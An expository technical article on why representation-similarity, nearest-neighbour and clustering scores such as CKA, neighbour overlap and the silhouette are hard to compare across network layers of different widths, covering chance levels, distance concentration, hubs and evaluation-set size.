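# Comparing representation scores across layers and models of different width

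## What it means for scores from different widths to be comparable

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations. The length of this list is the layer's width. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned often summarize a whole layer with one score, such as how closely it resembles a layer of another network. They then compare these scores across layers and networks of different widths. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA, now the dominant similarity score, to this field and reported from such comparisons that wider networks learn more similar representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that greater width can raise such scores even when two networks have nothing in common.

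Run n inputs through a network, write down the activation vector that one layer gives for each, and stack the vectors as rows. The result is an n-by-d matrix, the layer's representation, and d, the number of coordinates, is its width. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, use this definition in their survey of more than fifty similarity measures. Here are two invented layers with the same four pictures as inputs:

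| Input | Layer A (width 2) | Layer B (width 3) |
|---|---|---|
| cat 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| cat 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| truck 1 | −2, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| truck 2 | −2, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |

We can't subtract one matrix from the other because a row of A has two entries and a row of B has three. But both layers have the same list of inputs, and the inner product of two rows is a single number at any width. For the two cats, it is 4 in layer A and 2 in layer B. For cat 1 and truck 1, it is −4 in layer A and −2 in layer B. The inner products of all pairs of inputs form the Gram matrix, which is 4-by-4 for both layers because there are four inputs.

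### Three kinds of score

A similarity score takes two representations of the same inputs and returns one number. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such scores, defines it as a function of two matrices with equal n and possibly unequal d. A clustering score takes one representation and a set of labels, and measures how far apart the groups are relative to their spread. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on the activations without changing the network, and probe performance is its accuracy. In the example, the rule "a positive first coordinate means cat" is a perfect probe for both layers.

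A similarity score compares two representations, which may differ in width. A clustering or probe score is computed from a single representation, so width becomes a problem when someone compares a narrow layer's score with a wide layer's. These kinds of score overlap more than their definitions suggest. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA and CCA, a score based on correlated linear combinations, amount to the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two representations over a range of decoding tasks.

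### Where widths differ

Convolutional networks change width with depth. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets, which are image classifiers with shortcut connections between layers. Their networks for small images have three stages, and the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next. A channel is a grid of activations, one for each position in the image, so the width also depends on whether the researcher averages over the positions or flattens the grid. In the usual design, each side of the grid halves in length when the number of channels doubles. Averaging then gives a vector that doubles in length from stage to stage, while flattening gives one that halves.

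Language models of one family also differ in width. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers in four sizes from 200 million to 2 billion parameters, with widths of 640, 960, 1,280 and 1,600. Widths vary more in comparisons between families. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, with widths from roughly 190 to 8,200.

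Within a single transformer, whether a comparison crosses widths depends on which activations are compared. Each block adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. The addition requires both to have the same length, so the residual stream usually has the same width at every layer, including layers 5 and 25. The inner layer of a block's feed-forward part is wider, typically by a fixed multiple, so comparing its activations with the residual stream crosses widths. Wu and colleagues' design is an exception to the constant width across layers. It narrows the middle blocks, by default to 0.3 of the base width about three quarters of the way up, and it reached a lower language-modelling loss than constant-width models with as many parameters.

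### Effective dimension

Two layers of equal width can still differ greatly in how many of their directions do any work. Take the principal directions of a representation, the perpendicular directions along which its rows vary most, next most and so on, and call the variances along them λ₁ to λ_d. The effective dimension is the participation ratio:

effective dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

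It ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to the number of available directions, when the variance is the same in each (*Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, 2025).

Consider two layers that are both 4,096 wide, the width of the Llama 3 model studied in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025). In the first layer, every direction has variance 1, so the formula gives an effective dimension of 4,096² / 4,096 = 4,096. In the second, one direction holds 90% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest evenly. With the variances scaled to sum to 1, their squares sum to about 0.81, so the effective dimension is about 1/0.81, or 1.23. If the dominant direction held only half of the variance, the effective dimension would still be just under 4.

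The second spectrum is realistic. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe middle layers of language models in which a single direction carries more than 90% of the total squared length of the activations. The rows of their matrix are the tokens of one prompt, including the start-of-sequence marker, whose vector grows a thousandfold or more. When they removed the feed-forward contribution to that token in LLaMA3 8B, the compression disappeared. Chun and colleagues instead used the last token of each of 483 sentences and found the opposite pattern, with effective dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The results probably differ because the matrices have different rows. The effective dimension of a layer therefore means little unless one knows which inputs make up the matrix.

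Effective dimension can also fall as width grows. Nguyen and colleagues found long runs of layers in very wide or very deep ResNets where one principal direction explains most of the variance, but did not find them in the smaller networks.

### Same zero, same ceiling, same unit

Suppose a narrow layer scores 0.4 and a wide one 0.6. The difference reflects the layers rather than their widths only if both scores have the same zero, ceiling and unit.

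Scores from different widths have the same zero when their chance levels are equal. The chance level is the average score over many random shuffles of one representation's rows, which pair, for example, cat 1 in layer A with truck 2 in layer B. For clustering and probes, the labels take the place of the second representation. Neighbour overlap, the average share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, has the same chance level at any width. Gröger and colleagues prove that this level is k/(n−1) for k neighbours among n inputs, so 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs give about 0.01. The chance level of CKA, the cosine between two centered Gram matrices, rises with width.

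Many similarity scores have a nominal maximum of 1, but a layer's width can limit the highest score it can reach. Take a reference layer with 100 equally strong directions. A layer of width 25 can reproduce at most 25 of them, so its CKA with the reference cannot exceed √(25/100) = 0.5, whereas a layer of width 100 can reach 1. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines networks that compute the same function with different weights. For ReLU-type activations, the set of similarity scores that such networks can attain against a fixed reference never shrinks as they get wider, so widening them can raise the highest possible score and lower the lowest. For n inputs, these bounds stop changing at the latest n(n−1)/2 − 1 units above the smallest width that can compute the function, or 4,949 units for 100 inputs. Beyond that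 point, the bounds are the same for every function.

Scores share a unit when equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured. This is the hardest requirement to check because similarity has no general ground truth, as Klabunde and colleagues note in *ReSi*. In their earlier survey, they warn that a cosine of 0.95 looks nearly perfect but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees.

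Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found this problem experimentally in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to brain recordings from five experiments on monkeys. As they did so, they checked at what score a decoder trained on the artificial data could recover 90% of the task information in the recordings. For a score based on rotating one set of points onto the other, a value above 0.5 could be enough on one dataset, while another needed more than 0.8.

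A score can have the same zero at every width and still change its unit. Take CKA with unlimited inputs, so that unrelated layers score exactly 0 and identical ones 1. Give both layers the same width and spectrum, let them share some directions exactly, and make everything else independent:

| Width of both layers | Spectrum | What they share | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | flat | 1 direction | 0.1 |
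| 1,000 | flat | 1 direction | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | flat | 100 directions | 0.1 |
| 10 | 90% of variance in one direction | that direction | 0.999 |
| 10 | 90% of variance in one direction | one of the other nine | 0.0002 |

A CKA gain of 0.1 stands for one shared direction at width 10 and a hundred at width 1,000. Both are the same fraction of the layer, and that fraction may well be what a researcher wants to compare. However, CKA doesn't reliably measure it, even at constant width. In the last two rows, one direction in ten is shared, and CKA is nearly 1 or nearly 0 depending on which direction it is.

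*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that can be interpreted directly. It is the share of input triplets (A, B, C) for which two representations agree on whether A is closer to B or to C, so a score of 0.8 means they agree on 80% of triplets. If there are no ties, unrelated representations score 1/2 on average, regardless of n, d and the distribution.

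This is an improvement, but it has two limitations. First, a triplet counts the same whether the two distances differ by half or by a tiny amount. Second, a narrow layer cannot always reach a score of 1. If three points in a plane surround a fourth, 120 degrees apart, the centre is the nearest neighbour of all three. A one-dimensional layer cannot reproduce this arrangement, because a point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others.

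### The quantity and its estimate

The CKA table above already assumes unlimited n, so more inputs would not fix the problem it shows. Real studies use a finite number of inputs, so they only estimate the score over the whole input distribution. This causes a separate set of errors, which more inputs do fix.

Gröger and colleagues show how far apart the two can be. They construct two layers in which each coordinate mixes a shared signal with private noise, so that matching coordinates have correlation ρ. The true CKA is ρ² at every width. If n stays fixed while d grows, the estimate nevertheless climbs to 1. Averaging the numerator and the denominator of CKA separately gives a usable approximation for the values in between:

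estimated CKA ≈ (ρ² + d/n) / (1 + d/n)

Gröger and colleagues compared real models using 1,024 inputs, with d/n between 0.19 and 8. With ρ = 0.5, the true value is 0.25, but the formula gives 0.37 at d/n = 0.19 and 0.92 at d/n = 8. For unrelated layers it gives 0.16 and 0.89, so chance accounts for nearly the whole score at d/n = 8.

The ratio d/n comes from the relative sizes of the diagonal and off-diagonal entries in the Gram matrix. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, each of the n diagonal entries compares an input with itself and is about d, so their squares sum to about n·d². Each of the roughly n² off-diagonal entries compares two different inputs and varies around zero with a typical size of √d, so their squares sum to about n²·d. The first sum is about d/n times the second. When d far exceeds n, the diagonal dominates the matrix, and any two such layers look alike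 because the diagonal only reflects each input's similarity to itself, which carries no information about the layer.

When variance is uneven across dimensions, the chance level is the effective dimension divided by n instead of d/n. Two layers of the same transformer can therefore have different chance levels even though they have the same width.

Not every score depends on d/n in this way. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on d. For a linear probe, d/n instead determines how easily the probe can fit arbitrary labels on its training inputs.

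Effective dimension is itself a quantity that researchers have to estimate, and a small n distorts it in the other direction. When all neurons of a layer are available, a rule that Chun and colleagues derive reduces to

1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/true value

The rule assumes activation vectors of similar length and large values throughout. With 48 inputs, a layer whose true effective dimension is 100 is estimated at about 32, and a layer at 400 is estimated at about 43, so a fourfold difference is reduced to about a third. Using a tenth of the 483 sentences on Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimate kept the broad rise and fall across layers, but was much too low and hid the finer differences between layers.

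## Concentration of distances and scores based on nearest neighbours

Neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every width, which makes it attractive for comparing a narrow layer with a wide one. But a list of nearest neighbours is informative only if those neighbours are clearly closer than the other inputs. In a wide layer, all distances can become nearly equal, an effect known as the concentration of distances.

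### The theorem and relative contrast

In 1999 four database researchers, Beyer, Goldstein, Ramakrishnan and Shaft, gave a condition for it in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* Fix the number of inputs n, let the width d grow, and measure distances from a query, the input whose neighbours one wants to find. If

variance of the distance / (mean distance)² → 0

then for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest input is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest tends to 1. With ε = 0.01, the distances from the query to all n inputs eventually agree to within 1%. The theorem does not require independent coordinates. It also has a converse, which Durrant and Kabán proved in 2009 and which Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, apply to language models: if the ratio does not tend to zero, distances do not concentrate.

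Relative contrast measures how concentrated distances are at a finite width. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) defines it as the mean distance from a query divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour, with both distances averaged over queries. A contrast of 1 means that the nearest neighbour is no closer than a random input. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) uses the same name for a different ratio, the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest distance. As distances concentrate, this ratio falls to 0 instead of 1.

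### The Gaussian case

Take two inputs whose d activations are independent standard normal numbers. In each coordinate, their difference has variance 2, so the squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Summed over d coordinates, the squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The distance is the square root of this, and near the mean, taking the root multiplies small deviations by 1/(2√(2d)). Therefore:

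mean distance ≈ √(2d)

standard deviation ≈ √(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1

relative spread ≈ 1/√(2d)

The typical distance keeps growing with width, while the differences between distances stay the same size.

| Width | Mean distance | Relative spread | Nearest of 1,024 inputs | Relative contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 22% | about 1.9 | about 2.3 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 2.6% | about 36.4 | about 1.08 |
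| 4,096 | 90.5 | 1.1% | about 87.7 | about 1.03 |

Using more inputs helps only a little. He et al. show that contrast grows without limit as the number of inputs n increases, but very slowly when the width d is large. At width 768, going from a thousand inputs to a million raises contrast from about 1.08 to about 1.12.

The same pattern holds for other distributions, with different constants. Lopez Fune derives that the mean distance grows with √d while the standard deviation stays bounded, for any independent, identically distributed coordinates whose squared differences have finite variance. In his simulations of 500 points from seven distributions, including skewed and sparse ones, contrast fell as width grew from 2 to 10,000. Cosine similarity has the same problem, because the cosine between two independent centred vectors varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which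 is 0.036 at width 768 and 0.016 at width 4,096.

### Effective dimension takes the place of width

Now let the variances differ. Describe each input by its positions along the principal directions, and treat these as independent normal numbers with variances λ₁ to λ_d. The squared difference along direction j has mean 2λ_j and variance 8λ_j². The squared distance then has mean 2(λ₁ + … + λ_d) and variance 8(λ₁² + … + λ_d²). Dividing its standard deviation by its mean, and halving the result because of the square root, gives

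relative spread ≈ 1/√(2 × effective dimension)

The relative spread of distances depends on a layer's effective dimension, not directly on its width. A 4,096-wide layer with an effective dimension of 100 has a relative spread of about 7%, the same as a layer of width 100 with equal variances. When the effective dimension is this far below the width, the usual reason is that the coordinates are correlated. In the extreme case, duplicating every coordinate doubles a layer's width without changing its relative contrast.

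He and colleagues measured contrast on four collections of image features with 95,000 items each. As their measure of dimension, they counted the principal directions needed to hold 85% of the variance, which is not the participation ratio but serves the same purpose:

| Features | Width | Directions for 85% of variance | Relative contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT (local gradients) | 128 | 40 | 4.23 |
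| GIST (scene layout) | 384 | 71 | 1.78 |
| Colour histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 |
| Bags of visual words | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 |

The last collection is 26 times as wide as GIST but has nearly the same contrast, and the colour histograms are over ten times as wide as SIFT but have slightly higher contrast. This helps to explain why classifiers based on nearest neighbours remain fairly accurate on wide data. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting, Washio and colleagues, 2021) points out this accuracy and notes that full concentration would reduce such classifiers to guessing.

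Distances among close neighbours can still concentrate when the effective dimension is low. In the 4,096-wide layer where one direction holds 90% of the variance, the effective dimension is 1.23. Distances as a whole do not concentrate, because inputs at opposite ends of that direction are far apart. But inputs with nearly the same position along it differ almost only in the other 4,095 directions, where the relative spread of distances is again about 1%. An input's nearest neighbour is therefore one of the inputs with a similar position along the dominant direction, and which one it is depends on tiny differences in distance.

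### Clusters

Clusters have a similar effect. Suppose the inputs form two groups, each with independent standard normal coordinates around its own centre, and the centres are a distance Δ apart. The typical distance is √(2d) within a group and √(2d + Δ²) between groups. Whether neighbours come from the right group depends on the difference between these two values, compared with a standard deviation of about 1:

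| Width | Extra distance between groups if Δ = 5 | Extra distance if the centres differ by 0.5 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 768 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

If the separation Δ between the groups stays fixed as the width d grows, the noise in the added coordinates makes the groups harder to tell apart. If every added coordinate also separates the groups, they become easier to tell apart, and the condition of the theorem fails because the typical distances within and between groups keep a constant ratio. In general, added width makes the groups harder to tell apart when Δ² grows more slowly than √d, and easier when it grows faster.

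Ting and colleagues summarize the analysis of Beyer and colleagues as showing that, even in the favourable case, a search in high dimensions can meaningfully retrieve the members of the query's cluster but not pick out the single nearest one, because all members are about equally far from the query. Two layers can therefore have identical clusters but different nearest neighbours.

### The choice of norm

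One proposed remedy is to use a different distance measure. The p-norm distance adds up the p-th powers of the coordinate differences and takes the p-th root, so p = 2 gives the ordinary Euclidean distance. In tests with uniform data, He et al. found the highest contrast for p below 1. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim had reached the same conclusion for dense vectors in 2001.

Lowering p increases the relative spread only slightly. He and colleagues' formula for independent, identically distributed coordinates has the relative spread shrinking as 1/√d for every fixed p, so the choice of norm changes only the constant factor. For Gaussian coordinates, this constant is 0.71 for p = 2, 0.76 for p = 1 and 0.85 for p = 1/2. At width 4,096, going from p = 2 to p = 1/2 raises the relative spread from 1.1% to 1.3%. Higher contrast also doesn't guarantee that the neighbours are more alike in content.

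### Hubs

On average, each input appears on exactly k of the other inputs' lists of k nearest neighbours. But in many wide representations, a few inputs, called hubs, appear on a very large number of lists, while others, called antihubs, appear on none. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, describe how this harms classifiers, because hubs pass their labels on to too many inputs and the information in antihubs is lost.

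*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains hubs using the Gaussian case. Two independent high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. An input slightly closer to the centre than the others is therefore slightly closer to every other input. This effect does not fade as distances concentrate. For a typical query, about a third of the variance in squared distances comes from the other input's distance from the centre, whatever the width.

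Width alone does not produce hubs. Salvy and colleagues found none among points spread uniformly over a sphere, even in high dimensions, because no point there is more central than another. Following earlier work, they attribute hubs to uneven density. An input's nearest neighbours tend to lie towards denser regions, so inputs in those regions are neighbours to more of the others. Scaling all activation vectors to length 1, as many studies do before looking for neighbours, therefore helps only partly, because the vectors can still be unevenly spread over the sphere.

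They also measured hubness with k = 5 in widely used encoders on four image datasets and one music dataset. Without hubness, the most frequent 1% of inputs would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average input, and fewer than 1% of all inputs would be antihubs.

| Encoder | Width | Appearances of the top 1%, relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (images) | 1,024 | 4.4–6.5 | 10–14% |
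| Inception-v3 (images) | 2,048 | 5.7–12.9 | 20–28% |
| DINOv3 (images) | 4,096 | 8.0–10.1 | 20–26% |
| VGG16 (images) | 4,096 | 9.8–16.6 | 20–31% |
| CLAP (audio) | 1,024 | 4.9 | 9% |

The narrowest image encoder has the least hubness, but hubness does not always increase with width. On pictures of bedrooms, the top 1% of images appear in nearest-neighbour lists 12.9 times as often as average in Inception-v3 and 9.0 times as often in DINOv3, which is twice as wide. Scaling the vectors to length 1 lowered this ratio, averaged over encoders and datasets, from 8.8 to 6.0. Repeatedly rescaling distances until every input is equally far from its neighbours lowered it to 1.7.

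Text embeddings have hubs too. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) examines three BGE text encoders with widths of 384, 768 and 1,024 on databases of 100 to 100,000 documents. Hubs around the centre of the whole database were likely in small databases and less likely in larger ones. Comparing hubness between two layers therefore requires the same number of inputs as well as the same k.

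Not every hub is an artefact. Nielsen and colleagues studied five language models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 50,000 text snippets. They treated each snippet as a query and the ten tokens that the model ranked as most likely to come next as its neighbours. Every model had at least one extreme hub, a token that was a neighbour of more than 10,000 snippets. These hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are plausible next tokens in many contexts. The hubs also depended on the kind of text. When the model Pythia was tested on snippets from the Pile, a mixed collection of texts, the number of times each hub appeared as a neighbour had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in that collection, but only 0.25 with token frequency in a corpus of books. Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was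 not.

These benign hubs occur in the model's own prediction step, which uses probabilities rather than distances. Nielsen and colleagues prove that such probabilities concentrate only if they approach equality across all tokens. When they instead compared the snippets' last-layer vectors by Euclidean distance, they found hubs that were neighbours of snippets with unrelated meanings. Similarity scores between layers use this second kind of comparison, so the argument that hubs are harmless doesn't extend to them.

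### Neighbour overlap and its chance level

Neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in layer A that are also among its k nearest neighbours in layer B, averaged over all n inputs. It is 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both layers and 0 if no input has a neighbour that appears in both sets.

The chance level follows from a short argument. Choose one input and keep its list in layer A. Shuffling the inputs of layer B turns the other list into a random selection of k from the n − 1 other inputs. Each of the k neighbours in A is on it with probability k/(n−1), so the expected number of matches is k × k/(n−1), and dividing by k gives

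chance level = k/(n−1)

The formula for average random neighbour overlap does not depend on width or effective dimension. Gröger and colleagues remark in passing that concentration of distances inflates random neighbour overlap, but their own proof of the formula shows that it cannot inflate the average. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the formula holds for any two fixed representations, including those from layers with strong hubs.

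Hubs can still affect the score in two ways. A shuffle that pairs a hub in one layer with a hub in the other raises the overlap of many inputs at once, so individual shuffles vary more around the same average. If the same inputs are hubs in both layers under the true pairing, they also add matches throughout the data, even between inputs that are barely related. The chance level doesn't include these matches because shuffling breaks the true pairing.

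Concentration need not lower the score of two related layers. In the earlier construction, matching coordinates of two layers have correlation ρ, so the squared distances from any query in one layer have correlation ρ² with those in the other, at every width. Concentration shrinks the differences between distances and the noise in them by the same factor, and neighbour overlap depends only on the order of the distances. The silhouette depends on their size, so concentration can affect it. For wide layers with k equal to 1% of n, the overlap is about 0.04 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.4 for ρ = 0.9, regardless of d.

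This protection does not extend to cases where a layer becomes wider by adding directions that the other layer lacks. The correlation between distances then falls, and so does the overlap between nearest neighbours. Equal scores at different widths can therefore reflect different amounts of shared structure.

### Larger evaluation sets compare finer distances

The number of inputs affects these scores much more than the width does. With k = 10, the neighbours are the nearest 1% of inputs when n = 1,024 but the nearest 0.001% when n is a million, so a match requires the two layers to agree on much smaller differences in distance.

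Huh and colleagues (2024) used the smaller setting, with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia, to argue that vision and language models are converging on one representation of the world. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept these pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections. With the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When k was set to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable.

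Koepke and colleagues' explanation is that a small collection often contains no close match, so the nearest neighbour in both models is the same vaguely related item. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Neighbours did become more similar as the collection grew to a million items. The average cosine between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for DINOv2, and the average for captions rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for OpenLLaMA. Koepke and colleagues add that most of the matches left in the largest collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, so 0.008 probably overstates the agreement.

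The chance level also falls, from about 0.01 to less than one in a million, so the final score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues consider this ratio irrelevant, since two identical representations would agree at every scale. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also argue that the decline is not an artefact of the score, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections.

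Shi and colleagues replied that the decline comes at least partly from the change of scale. They prove that the expected number of mismatched neighbours depends on how many inputs the second model moves across the boundary between neighbours and non-neighbours. With k fixed, a larger evaluation set moves this boundary closer to the query. Evaluation sets of different sizes therefore test the same two models at different distances, and the results can disagree about whether the models pass.

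They then measured overlap on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. At k = 10, the median overlap for 15 vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. On a plot of log overlap against log n, these pairs had a median slope of −0.57. The median was −0.21 when both models were vision models, and only −0.01 when both were Pythia models trained from different random seeds. Overlap due to chance alone would have a slope of −1. At equal k/n, the medians for k = 100 stayed within 4% of those for k = 10, whereas those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. A preregistered test that replaced the language models with sentence encoders confirmed the stability for k = 10 and k = 100. They had also planned to test the theorem directly, but did not, because every method for estimating the required quantities failed a preliminary check on synthetic data.

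The two papers report the same measurements but interpret the decline differently. Two simple models help to judge between the interpretations. In the first, the layers share only the division of inputs into ten equally large groups, and each layer orders the members of a group independently. In the second, no scale is special, and each pair of matching coordinates in two wide layers has correlation 0.5.

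| Overlap at k = 10 | n = 256 | n = 16,384 | Falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.039 | 0.0006 | 64 |
| Ten shared groups, nothing else | 0.41 | 0.006 | 67 |
| All coordinates with correlation 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 14 |
| Measured median, vision–language | 0.091 | 0.0085 | 11 |

If the models shared only a few broad groups, overlap would fall about as fast as chance overlap does. The measured decline is much slower and close to that of the second model, in which the layers agree to the same degree on coarse and fine structure. This doesn't prove that real models are related in this way, since groups nested within groups could also give a slow decline. But the fall at fixed k is only weak evidence that vision and language models agree on categories and disagree on details.

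Koepke and colleagues tested this claim more directly on ImageNet, a set of photographs labelled by class, with long captions. The rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of each representation and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest, while each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising. This supports their reading, but another of their results fits it less well. Within single classes, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For the class averages, it was about 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models), so by this measure the gap is about as large between categories as within them.

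Both papers imply that comparisons across widths should use the same inputs and the same k for every pair of layers, and should match k/n where the number of inputs has to differ. Matching k/n is not enough if the data differ in kind. Koepke and colleagues gradually added captions from a dataset with several generated captions for each picture. The nearest neighbour of a caption can then be another caption of the same picture, which has no counterpart on the image side. Overlap fell at k = 1, k = 10 and also k = n/100, although the models had not changed.

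## Clustering and class-separation scores

Clustering scores, unlike neighbour overlap, depend on the size of distances, so a wide layer can score close to zero even though a simple rule separates its classes almost perfectly. This applies both to known classes and to groups found by a clustering algorithm.

### The silhouette

For each input, let a be the mean distance to the other members of its own class and b the mean distance to the members of the nearest other class. Then

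silhouette of an input = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A layer's score is the average of its inputs' scores. It is close to 1 when the classes are tight and far apart. An input scores 0 when it is as far from its own class as from the nearest other class.

In one example, two equally large classes have independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and their means are 6 apart along one direction and equal in all others. At width 100, the mean distance within a class, a, is about √200 = 14.1, and the mean distance between classes, b, is about √(200 + 36) = 15.4, so the silhouette is 1.2/15.4, or 0.08. At width 2, the square-root approximation is too inaccurate, but the exact mean distances are a ≈ 1.8 and b ≈ 6.2, so the silhouette is about 4.4/6.2, or 0.71.

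| Width | a | b | Silhouette | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 0.08 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 0.009 | 99.9% |

The best classifier uses only the direction that separates the classes, and cuts halfway between the means. The cut is 3 standard deviations from each mean, so it misclassifies about 1 input in 740 at any width. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, calculate the same kind of limit for two classes with means 1 apart. They get a maximum accuracy of 69%, which all three classifiers they tested reached.

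The silhouette has no way to ignore the other directions. Each adds 2 to the average squared distance, both within and between classes. For a squared gap Δ² that is small compared with d, expanding the square root gives

silhouette ≈ Δ² / (4d)

If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the total within-class variance takes the place of d.

The score can also stay the same when the classes become easier to separate. Suppose the class means differ by 0.5 in every coordinate. The silhouette is then about 0.06 at both width 10 and width 1,000, because the squared distance between the means grows as fast as the noise. The best possible accuracy, however, rises from 79% to practically 100%.

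Subtracting the chance level doesn't make silhouette scores comparable across widths. With two classes of equal size, shuffled labels give a silhouette of about zero at every width, so the subtraction barely changes the scores. The same separation still gives different scores in narrow and wide layers.

### Choosing a clustering and comparing layers

Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, prove that the silhouette tends to zero when distances concentrate and n stays fixed. Their main subject is deep clustering, where a network produces both an embedding and a division of the inputs into clusters. Researchers commonly score each clustering in its own embedding and pick the one with the highest score. Wang and Ye show that this can select the worse clustering even if the score ranks all clusterings correctly within each embedding. Their theorem assumes that switching embeddings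 can raise the score by more than any change of clusters would. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion, but it holds in the example above, where going from width 1,000 to width 100 raises the silhouette ninefold without changing any input's class.

They also simulated 1,000 inputs in 20 clusters, with 50,000 coordinates. When only 50 coordinates distinguished the clusters and the noise was strong, scores on the full data did poorly at identifying the right clustering. The scores did much better when another 10,000 coordinates carried weak differences between clusters. Each of these differences was a tenth as large, but together they raised the average squared distance between cluster centres from 100 to 300.

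Wang and Ye's remedy is to score every clustering in every embedding and average the scores over a group of embeddings that rank the clusterings similarly. This works for choosing a clustering, but it cannot show which layer separates a fixed set of labels best, because it gives identical clusterings identical scores by design.

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, Powell (2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He tested 24 clustering scores on five Gaussian clusters in 5 to 350 dimensions and measured how far each score's value at the correct number of clusters stood out from its values with one cluster more or fewer. For well-separated clusters, this margin was stable or grew with the number of dimensions for all but one score.

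The two results are compatible, because Powell compares scores within one width. One of his examples, the Ball–Hall index, is the mean squared distance of inputs from their cluster centre, so lower values are better. It grows in proportion to d, which would make every wide dataset look worse than a narrow one. But it grows even faster when the inputs are grouped into too few clusters, so the index still identifies the right number. His analysis also assumes that the distances between clusters grow with width, as they do when every coordinate separates the classes.

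Benchmarks of clustering scores mostly test how well a score compares clusterings of the same dataset. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) tests 26 scores on 16,177 synthetic datasets by whether each score ranks a dataset's candidate clusterings correctly. A score can do well on this test even if its values aren't comparable across different widths.

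Researchers nevertheless compare such values. In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) include the silhouette in a profile of 27 text-embedding models with widths from 384 to 4,096. They cluster each model's embeddings using k-means with six different numbers of clusters, keep the highest silhouette, and divide it by the largest value from any model. This puts the silhouette on the same scale as the other 14 measures in the profile, but doesn't change the ratio between a narrow model's silhouette and a wide model's.

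*A Matryoshka Hierarchical RAG for Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) concludes from silhouette scores that shortening its embeddings does not degrade the clusters they form. Its document-search system uses matryoshka embeddings, which are trained to remain usable when only the first coordinates are kept. The study clustered documents using the first 64, 128, 256 or 512 coordinates and compared these clusters with those from all 768. Across three datasets, the shorter embeddings had the higher silhouette in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest difference was at 64 coordinates, where the shorter embeddings scored 0.54 and the full ones 0.45.

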